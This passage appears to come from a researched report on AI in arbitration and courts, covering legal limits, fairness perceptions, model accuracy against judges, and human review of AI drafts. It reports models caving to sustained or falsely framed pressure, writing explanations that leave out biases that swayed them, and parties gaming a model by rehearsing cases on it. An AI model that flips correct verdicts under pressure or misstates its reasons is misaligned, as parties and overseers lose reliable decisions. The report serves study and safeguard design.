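The law restricts what an arbitrator may delegate, but the provider of a fully automated service like Arbitrus could claim that it has no human arbitrator who could delegate anything. If a court agreed with Evans, the service's output would not be an arbitration award.

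#### Whether federal law overrides the ban

David Horton doubts that a state could ban AI in arbitration, and *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) supports his view. In that case, the US Supreme Court used the Federal Arbitration Act to strike down a Californian rule that protected consumers' ability to bring class claims, because the rule interfered with fundamental attributes of arbitration. A company whose contract calls for an AI-drafted award could argue that section 1282.1 likewise interferes with the procedure both sides chose.

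It could add that California singles out arbitration. SB 574 does not ban judges from delegating to AI, and only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard, under which judges should check AI output for errors and bias. The June draft would have made judges disclose their use of AI, but legislators dropped that too. Los Angeles County's main trial court is testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand. Anyone who accepts the principled case should want stricter limits on judges than on arbitrators, since judges exercise the power of the state over people who never agreed to be there.

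California could reply that its rule leaves arbitration fast, private and final, and only requires that the arbitrator do the deciding. If "arbitrator" in the federal Act means a person, as Evans argues, the rule protects arbitration as Congress understood it. The Supreme Court also let California apply its own procedural rules in *Volt Information Sciences v. Stanford University* (1989), where the contract chose California law. The company's argument therefore seems strongest when both sides knowingly chose an AI draft under federal law, and weakest when the contract only names an arbitration body and California's law. Courts cannot test this on awards made under the new section until 2027.

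### Do people find human judges fairer?

One argument for letting only humans decide depends on public opinion. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that replaced its judges with AI might lose the public's obedience as well as its respect.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in two experiments with a large American sample. Participants read short descriptions of a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentencing. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the party had a hearing and whether people could understand how the decision was reached. They compared how fair participants thought the procedure was.

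Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap". But a hearing raised the ratings of both, so participants evidently saw some point in addressing a machine. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an understandable decision could score about as well as a human judge who did not.

Surprisingly, the gap had more to do with beliefs that a human would be accurate and thorough than with whether the party had a voice or the judge understood the party's position. Chen and colleagues infer that good evidence of superior accuracy could shrink or remove the gap. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and it shows which beliefs accompanied the fairness ratings, not what caused them. Still, it weakens the case for resting Waldron's argument on public opinion.

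In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons also made decisions seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had made them. They used data from 4,250 participants in three scenarios of decisions by public bodies.

In a larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human decided, an algorithm decided, or a human decided after consulting the algorithm's recommendation. The mixed procedure closed the fairness gap, even when the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. It closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

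The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate. Public approval is a poor measure of whether a human has really decided. A provider could satisfy most of the public with an arbitrator who signs after a quick look, but the Quebec court would probably find that the same arbitrator had abdicated.

#### The hearing or the human

Suppose the homeowner can choose between a human arbitrator who decides on documents without giving reasons, and an AI that lets her explain her photographs, asks her questions and explains its decision. The 2022 experiments suggest that many people would consider the AI's procedure about as fair. They do not show that a hearing always matters more than having a human decide, because here the AI offers a hearing and reasons and the human offers neither. If the human arbitrator offered both, people would probably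 again consider the human's procedure fairer.

For small disputes, the hearing is likely to be the more valuable improvement because human decision-makers so often leave it out. A legislator who cares about participation could do more for the homeowner by guaranteeing her a chance to speak and a reasoned answer than by guaranteeing only that a person reads her file. Participants in these experiments were also judging other people's cases. Someone who has just lost $8,000 may feel differently, whether the decision came from a machine or an inattentive judge.

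## Whether AI decides as well as human judges

The fairness experiments of 2022 suggest that people who prefer a human judge do so largely because they expect one to be more accurate. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested that expectation by giving AI models two cases that other scholars had given to American federal judges.

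### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a case that 61 federal judges had decided for an earlier study by Klerman and Spamann. The only question in the case is whether Nebraska or Kansas law applies. A woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court has already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get the full amount under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages when the judges took part. Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap later, in 2019.

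Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which gave eight versions of the case:

- The court: a Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and the researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived.
- The accident: it happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
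- The sympathetic party: details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs made either Parker or Rodgers more likeable.

In one version, the case is heard in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, both friends lived in Kansas and Parker is the sympathetic party. On the researchers' reading, Kansas law applies and she gets only $250,000. Of the 11 judges who received this version, 2 reached that result, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached it in all 25 runs.

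The judges had 50 minutes to read the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the legal sources. GPT-5 received the same documents 200 times, 25 for each version, and gave the expected answer every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges or GPT-5.

### Error or discretion

Whether GPT-5 judged better depends partly on what judges should do. Formalists think a judge should apply the law as written and leave its consequences to the legislature. Legal realists observe that judges also respond to what seems fair or sensible, and many realists approve. A formalist would hold Parker to the $250,000 cap whenever Kansas law applies, while a judge who has just read about her injuries might look for a way to award her the full amount. The judges in the experiment applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, though the law required it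 in 46 percent.

Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors. South Dakota's test lists several connections to weigh, including the place of injury, and treats the friends' shared home state as only the likely answer. A judge could reasonably choose the other state. Splitting the judges by court makes a large difference:

| Court | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 runs that did |
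|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (open standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |

Only the Wyoming rule has a clearly correct answer. Two of the three judges who departed from it cited a public-policy exception to avoid the cap. Thirteen judges are too few for a precise comparison.

However, discretion does not justify every departure from the expected answer. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from it, 14 reasoned that the friends lived in different states. Rodgers had moved away after the accident, but the test depends on where people lived when it happened. This was a plain mistake, and GPT-5 never made it. Judges in real cases have clerks and more than 50 minutes, so they would probably make it less often.

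GPT-5's perfect score also covers only one legal problem, run 200 times. The choice of model matters too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, while several older models scored between 75 and 92 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it chose the friends' home state every time, which was the right answer in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

### An appeal over war crimes

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question in his appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported reversal. The defendant was described as either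 remorseful and active in reconciliation work, or unrepentant and contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that should not affect a purely legal question.

The 31 federal judges who had taken the original test were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant, and precedent had no clear effect on their decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, showed the opposite pattern. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did about 91 percent of law students, but only about 40 percent of the judges did.

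Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly is generous. The model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported doing so, but also in about three quarters of runs when precedent pointed the other way. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a court could lawfully uphold the conviction despite them, but the results suggest that the model tends to agree with the lower court. That tendency would make it of little use to people appealing wrong decisions.

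Not every model was indifferent to sympathy, either. Llama 4 Scout favoured the remorseful defendant, and at one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unrepentant one. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it, and Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries removed the cues for sympathy. But those cues were also in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so differences between the models are a more likely explanation.

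Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like a student and few people think students make better judges. This does not quite follow, since students could be better at following precedent and worse at much else that the experiment did not measure. They are more persuasive when they imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that need only the mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

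### Asking the same question twice

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether the leading models of the time answer the same legal question consistently. They wrote 500 questions based on American appeals in which the judges had disagreed, and put each question to each model 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 11 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50 percent. They compared the models to a Virginia judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin, and whom the state's supreme court removed in 2007. A legal expert who read some of the contradictory answers found none of them unsound; the answers differed in the weight given to the same arguments.

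A question counted toward the 50 percent if even one answer in 20 differed from the rest, though people sometimes cite the figure as the share of all answers that varied.

The closest measurement for newer models comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which tested 20 model set-ups on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When the large commercial models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1) received only the facts and the legal question, they gave their usual answer 89 to 97 percent of the time.

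The two studies measure consistency differently, so the large difference between their figures doesn't show how much the models have improved since 2025. A model that gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time on every question would still give a different answer at least once in 20 tries on 46 percent of the questions.

Tests outside the law suggest that close cases are the least stable. For *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta chose items on which models tend to be unsure and asked nine models to judge, for example, whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Verdicts changed 2 to 9 percent of the time even though nothing of substance was different. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI compared answers from two closely matched chatbots, and 21 percent of its verdicts changed on an identical rerun. A court using AI could therefore have overall results that look steady while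 the outcomes of close cases depend on chance.

Human judges also disagree with each other. Among the South Dakota judges who received the same accident location, two picked at random would have disagreed 40 to 48 percent of the time. The outcome for the homeowner with the loose tiles already depends partly on which judge she gets, and a model that gives the same answer 95 percent of the time could make it depend less on chance.

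A court can also rerun software cheaply, which it cannot do with a judge. Suppose it runs the software five times on each case and refers the case to a judge unless all five answers agree. In cases where the software gives its usual answer 95 percent of the time, about 23 percent go to a judge. Where it gives that answer 70 percent of the time, about 83 percent do.

Rerunning a model does not catch a mistake that it makes every time. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-4.1 applied the wrong state's law in every Wyoming run. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of 30 questions about contracts 12 times. It gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of the questions, but four of those 25 answers were wrong.

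Using several different models should catch more of these errors. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the models was the best easily obtained predictor of which verdicts would later change. But models can make the same mistakes. The three that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, but with the courts only 46 to 54 percent of the time.

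### The better-argued side

A judge should respond to good arguments without simply rewarding the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having four AI models of different ability write arguments for both sides of each appeal. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half its cases if advocacy made no difference. When large commercial models judged the appeals, the more persuasive advocate won 60 to 63 percent of the time on average, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66 to 79 percent of the time.

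Some of this is legitimate, since a better advocate may find a point that the other missed. However, giving advocates the arguments from the real case helped them only slightly. Two law graduates also compared pairs of the advocates' arguments. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them as the weakest, so the AI judges were probably responding to something the graduates didn't value. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Good lawyers also sway human judges, and the experiment had no human judges for comparison.

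The builder could therefore gain an advantage over the homeowner by using a better chatbot to write his claim. He could gain more by learning which model will decide it. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer arguments, while Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the side that made more. A firm with hundreds of disputes could discover such preferences by rehearsing its cases on the model, as the AAA's simulator already allows for the AAA's own tool. A court would have trouble forbidding these tactics because they need no false statements or hidden instructions.

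The order of the arguments can also change the decision. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 18 percent of trials with the large commercial models, and in 58 percent with the least stable small one. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since identical runs sometimes disagree too. Such variation could explain all of the 11 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was otherwise very consistent. A court can run each case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the winner changes.

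#### When only one side argues

Suttle and Lillis's test of one-sided argument matters for small claims because many people never answer a claim against them. They first asked each model to decide without arguments, then gave it an argument only for the side it had ruled against. The large commercial models changed their answer in 7 to 19 percent of trials. The large models with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek and Qwen, changed theirs in 74 to 93 percent. Courts may well prefer downloadable models because they can keep confidential files on their own computers. A court using one would need a strong safeguard for people who don't respond, such as requiring the claimant to prove each element of the claim.

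The way a party objects also affects whether a model changes its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55 to 66 percent of trials when the opposing argument came as a reply to its decision, but in 11 to 18 percent when the same argument came in a new request. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its answer when the argument came as a reply.

*Jagged Judges* found larger effects from sustained pressure. Scripted objections changed 25 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, and a second AI that adapted its arguments over ten rounds changed 62 to 91 percent. Where the researchers knew the right answer, most changes were from right to wrong. One of the more effective tactics was to claim falsely that three independent reviewers disagreed. These were not legal cases, and a court would not let one party argue alone with the judge for ten rounds. But a service that lets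 a dissatisfied party ask for reconsideration should start a new run with both sides' submissions instead of continuing the old conversation.

### Who the parties are

GPT-5 treated sympathetic and unsympathetic parties alike in the accident case, but AI models have shown bias in other tests. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that AI models gave less weight than people to prestige, such as a high social position. But they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Replacing judges with AI could therefore reduce one bias and increase another.

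A model's written reasons are a poor guide to what influenced its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI models compared pieces of writing that carried irrelevant labels about who wrote them. Labels giving the writer's age strongly affected the verdicts, but the models almost never mentioned them in their explanations. Gender labels had no systematic effect. Human judges can also leave their motives out of their reasons, and none of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy.

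A more informative test is to change a party's identity and see whether the result changes. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in Korean courts, varies gender, nationality, regional origin and social status while keeping the other facts the same. A court could do this in live cases by swapping the parties' names and backgrounds and running the file through the AI again. A human judge cannot be tested this way on a single case, because the judge cannot forget having decided it.

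Swapping names would not reveal every disadvantage. If a model rates text higher when it reads like a lawyer's, it will rate the homeowner's account lower under any name. To test for this, a court could have someone rewrite her submission in professional language, without adding facts or arguments, and compare the model's results for the two versions.

### Why the tiles came loose

In the two judicial experiments, the models received the facts and had to apply the law. Most small claims are harder in a different way, because the parties disagree about what happened. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that training a model on legal texts does not help it establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Nor does such training help it establish whether a builder tiled over damp plaster.

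Judges also have to decide cases when the evidence is too thin. They do so by applying the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. A program that always picks the more plausible story could find for the builder because his account is detailed, even though he hasn't proved what he had to. Linna and Linna make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often models make this mistake.

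The experiments therefore support AI most strongly in disputes where the facts are agreed and a clear rule decides the outcome, such as whether a claim arrived before a fixed deadline or how much interest is due on an undisputed invoice. Their support is weaker where the law leaves room for judgement, as in deciding how much to deduct for poor work. The newer models are fairly consistent in these disputes, but the quality of the advocacy affects their decisions, and there is no agreed answer to score them against.

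The experiments do not cover disputes that depend on which witness to believe or what a photograph shows, or the muddled submissions that people write without a lawyer. They also do not test how well a judge decides with an AI's help. Studies of closed cases from small claims courts or ombudsmen could fill part of this gap, especially cases where the truth came out later. For example, if someone eventually lifted the homeowner's tiles and found damp plaster underneath, researchers could give the original file to judges and to software and see which decided correctly.

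## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Three of the four positions depend on a person to correct the software's mistakes. A clerk rechecks doubtful files after AI has sorted them, an arbitrator corrects a draft before signing it, or a judge decides the case afresh when the loser appeals. If automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, is strong, these checks add delay and formal approval but little protection against errors. Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct answers.

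### Four minutes per case

Some of the best evidence comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue there to collect them, and defendants respond in only 6 percent of the court's debt collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and the court's staff have to check whether the debt is too old or the amount is wrong because no opponent will point it out.

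The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases brought by debt buyers in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students independently checked each file, using guidelines the researchers had developed with the court's judges and attorneys. The researchers went with the majority view.

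| What the court should have done | Share of judgments | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refused judgment | 4% | The debt was past the four-year time limit |
| Reduced the amount | 10% | The company asked for more than in its original complaint |
| Required a correction first | 32% | No evidence supported the debtor's last known address |

In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, but the court had refused none of the 92 on these grounds. Automation bias cannot explain this, because the attorneys had no AI recommendation to follow. Lack of time is a more likely cause. The law students who did the audit spent an average of 14 minutes on each file. At that pace, 30,000 files a year would take about 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each.

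### An assistant that cites the case file

The researchers worked with the court to build a "Default Assistant", which recommends an answer on each legal requirement and leaves the decision to a person. It works in six steps:

1. Software converts the scanned file into text and splits it by page.
2. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
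4. A separate program looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
5. The model uses the remaining quotes to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.
6. The reviewer can open the cited page, see the quote highlighted, and accept or reject the recommendation.

For example, if the assistant's output classifies a debt as recent enough, it might cite a sentence in the complaint that gives the date of the last payment as December 4, 2022. The reviewer can check that citation in seconds.

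The fourth step guards against invented sources, which the arbitrator in the Quebec case failed to check for. It does not help if the second step misses a relevant page, or if the model misunderstands a genuine quote. A reviewer who opens only the cited pages could confirm every citation and still miss a bank statement on another page that shows a different date.

Citations should help reviewers catch errors better than persuasive explanations do. Worledge and colleagues point to earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce this. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. When AI highlighted the relevant passages, the students finished 30 percent faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries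 alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is a reason for arbitration bodies to invest in linking their drafts to the evidence before investing in better summaries.

### The trial with 66 law students

To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then had them review real files, with a limit of ten minutes per file. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Everyone used the same checklist of seven requirements.

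On average, students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster per requirement. Accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 percent, and the time per requirement fell from about 49 to 37 seconds. All seven requirements took a little over four minutes with the assistant and nearly six without it.

The improvement was very uneven across the defects that matter most to a debtor:

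| Defect in the file | Found without the assistant | Found with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Court should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Company should correct its papers | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 |

The assistant clearly helped students notice inflated amounts, but for the most serious defects, the results with and without it differed by a single review. Much of the overall gain came from students with the assistant being less likely to reject papers that were in order.

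The students followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them. On several requirements, students with the assistant in a few cases accepted a mistake that students without it had avoided. The benefit from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

Law students with ten minutes per file are an imperfect stand-in for court staff. They worked from an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use, and for one session rather than months. Without AI they found 8 of 11 of the most serious defects, while the court had acted on none of the six such defects in its own sample. Real staff therefore have more room to improve, and the assistant might help them more than it helped the students. Court attorneys also know the work much better than the students, which could help them spot a wrong recommendation, but on the fiftieth file of the day they may be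 more tempted to click "Satisfied" without opening the citation. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether the students' results hold under a real caseload.

### The errors that remain after review

After a review, a decision can be wrong because the reviewer missed the machine's mistake or because the reviewer changed a correct answer. The total is:

remaining error = machine errors missed + correct outputs wrongly changed

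= m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and s is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose m is 8 percent, c is 50 percent and s is 1 percent.

0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.04 + 0.0092 = 4.9 percent

In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 800 mistakes. Reviewers correct 400 of them and spoil 92 good decisions, so 492 wrong decisions remain. Small changes in the reviewers' behaviour can wipe out the benefit (these figures are invented):

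| Machine error | Mistakes caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 90% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 8% | 50% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 8% | 10% | 1% | 8.1% |
| 8% | 50% | 5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.5% |

In the last three rows, the court would have made fewer mistakes without the reviewer. The last row is the most awkward for supporters of human sign-off, because its reviewer is just as careful as the one in the second row. As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to change wrongly.

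The Los Angeles trial suggests that spoiling, where reviewers replace a correct answer with a wrong one, is a real problem. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time and students using it about 94 percent. The trial did not show that this difference was statistically significant. If the students caught just over half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have spoiled roughly 3 percent of its correct answers to end up at 94 percent, and more than that if they caught more mistakes.

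The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but a court doesn't have to. Sending back a valid claim because of a doubtful address delays the company, while approving a claim that is too old can cost a debtor part of their wages. A court could reasonably accept several unnecessary corrections to prevent one wrongly approved claim.

### Judges and risk scores

Criminal courts have used software recommendations for longer than civil courts, but judges often ignored them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to score how likely someone is to miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can then release the person without payment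 or demand cash bail.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on tools that make recommendations to judges, reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges often agreed with recommendations they had not seen. In an experiment covering 1,891 cases, researchers showed the judge the recommendation in about half, chosen at random. Judges agreed with 70 percent of the recommendations they had not seen and 75.5 percent of those they had, so the tool changed the outcome in only about one case in 18.

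In Wisconsin, seeing the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to judges' error rate. An error meant releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or demanding cash bail from someone who would have done neither. But the judges did better than the tool would have done alone. Its recommendations were harsher than their decisions, and when judges saw a recommendation for cash bail, they still released 48 percent of people without payment. Human review worked in the sense that judges rejected many bad recommendations.

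The review also covers a study in which Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia's sentencing tool influenced judges less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias.

That conclusion may depend on the setting. Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only about 18 percent of the inmates the tool classes as high risk reoffend. The officials probably do not know this, because the system does not display that figure.

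Reviewers also differ in skill. The review describes a study of 62 bail judges in which some did better than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release people facing charges of violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

### Why a draft is harder to reject than a score

A risk score covers only one question, and the judge still has to make the decision. Disagreeing with the score takes no extra work, since the judge just chooses the other option. The judge may also know things that the score doesn't reflect, such as how the person behaved in court.

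A drafted award contains the decision, the supporting facts and the reasons. If the arbitrator in the tile dispute disagrees with a score that puts the chance of defective work at 30 percent, she can ignore it. If she disagrees with a five-page draft, she has to find the evidence it left out and write new reasons, which could take hours, while accepting the draft takes a minute. The fact that risk scores influence arbitrators little is therefore weak evidence that they will resist drafts.

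Judges have already missed obvious mistakes in AI drafts. Two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations, according to Lawfare. A misread photograph is much harder to catch than an invented citation, which is one of the easiest errors to spot.

In the largest experiment on AI assistance for judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. One group received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant but only a general technology course, and the third received the course alone. The assistant, JudgeGPT, draws on about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses.

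In districts where about a fifth of judges had the assistant and the targeted training, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. This seems high, since it implies each of those judges resolved roughly 30 percent more. The rate of appeals did not rise. When another AI compared judges' opinions from before and after the experiment, it preferred the later ones more often among judges with the assistant and targeted training than in the control group. To check this measure, the researchers pooled ratings from two Pakistani lawyers, which agreed with the AI's about 71 percent of the time.

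None of this measures how many AI mistakes the judges caught. A losing party may not notice a mistake or be able to afford an appeal, and the researchers won't know for years how many judgments higher courts reverse. An opinion can also be better written and still get the facts wrong. The risk is real because about a fifth of the judges' prompts left part of the substance to the AI, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little direction.

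The training did shift judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions. This is a sensible way to reduce the burden on reviewers, because a judge can compare an edited paragraph with the original in a minute, but checking a statement about what the law is may take as long as researching it from scratch.

### Giving reviewers enough time

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough. The bias also depends on motivation and on how an organisation arranges the work, which the provider does not control. The court or company using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it, but the duty to enable awareness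 falls on the provider.

A warning on the screen will not help an attorney who has four minutes to review 55 pages. A court that relies on human review should therefore work out how long a proper check takes and limit each reviewer's caseload to match. If a proper check takes half an hour, one person can do about 14 in a seven-hour day. A provider that expects 60 a day allows only seven minutes for each, and so accepts that most drafts will be skimmed.

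Courts with too few staff to check every case properly could check a smaller number thoroughly. They could start with cases where the AI gives different answers on repeated runs, cases involving large sums, and default judgments, where no opponent will point out mistakes. AI would in effect decide the cases nobody checks, and the court should tell the parties so.

### Evidence before the recommendation

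Whether reviewers see the AI's assessment before or after making their own judgment also matters. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain without special legal training to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system's assessments were right in the first two cases and deliberately wrong in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment, and the other half saw the assessment first.

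In the third case, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it first. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could change their answer, only 43 percent were right, compared with 34 percent of the other group when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. This difference was not statistically significant.

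Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment, but many others settled on a "medium" probability of guilt when the evidence clearly pointed one way. An arbitrator could compromise in the same way. One who would have taken $3,000 off the builder's invoice might take off only $1,500 after reading a draft that awards the builder the full amount.

Seeing the AI's recommendation first helped when it was right. Among people who saw it first, 63 percent judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged alone. Hiding the recommendation altogether would lose this benefit.

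A court could get some of both by having the reviewer read the evidence and record a provisional decision with brief reasons before opening the AI's draft. A reviewer who then changes their mind would have to name the evidence that persuaded them. If the reviewer still disagrees with the draft, the case could go to a second person who has seen neither answer. The experiment did not test these extra steps, and its participants were not judges, but its results suggest that recording a first view is not enough if the reviewer can abandon it without explanation. On appeal, too, a judge who reads the AI's decision first may not be giving the case a fresh review.

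### Planted errors and override rates

Courts usually cannot tell whether a reviewer missed a mistake, because nobody has established the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a major obstacle to enforcing the EU's rule. A court could still test reviewers by planting a known mistake in each of several drafts that it has already checked thoroughly, then mixing those drafts into the reviewer's ordinary work. It would count how many of the planted mistakes the reviewer catches and make sure that none reaches the parties.

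The evidence that this would make reviewers more careful is indirect. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed students about their use of legal AI. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across any. This may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more invented citations.

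Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes, if they resemble the mistakes the software really makes. A reviewer who catches every fake citation may still not notice that the software left out a photograph. The court also needs to plant enough errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, whereas catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 percent. Most courts would have to pool results across reviewers before drawing conclusions.

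Without such tests, a published override rate (how often reviewers change the AI's output) is a poor measure of quality. Suppose the machine is wrong in 8 percent of cases. Reviewers who fix half of its mistakes and wrongly change 1 percent of its correct outputs will change 4.9 percent of decisions. Reviewers who fix only a tenth of its mistakes and wrongly change 4.5 percent of its correct outputs will also change 4.9 percent. The first group leaves 4.9 percent of decisions wrong, and the second leaves 11.3 percent.

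A court or arbitration body should therefore publish the override rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, the time spent per case, and a second reader's verdict on a random sample of the changes. Few providers will probably volunteer these figures. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, having a human review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision closed the fairness gap, so a provider may see little to gain from proving how carefully its reviewers work. Legislators or large customers would probably have to require the figures, and the provider would have to keep the AI's original version alongside the signed one.

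## Whether the system can be audited and who answers for it

If an arbitration body keeps only the signed award, nobody can later tell how much of the AI's draft the arbitrator changed, or whether the software processed a homeowner's photographs. An audit trail records the inputs, the software version, the outputs and the human changes, so that someone can examine a single disputed decision. Finding out whether the system decides well in general requires a different kind of audit that compares many decisions, because even a fully documented award can have the same flaw as hundreds of others.

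### The record of one decision

Suppose an arbitrator decides the dispute over the loose tiles with the help of an AI draft. The log might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:15 | Builder files | Contract, invoice for $8,000, 14 text messages |
| 9 March, 16:40 | Homeowner files | Six photographs, another tiler's $3,000 repair estimate |
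| 16 March, 09:00 | Software starts | Exact model version, settings, full text of the provider's instructions |
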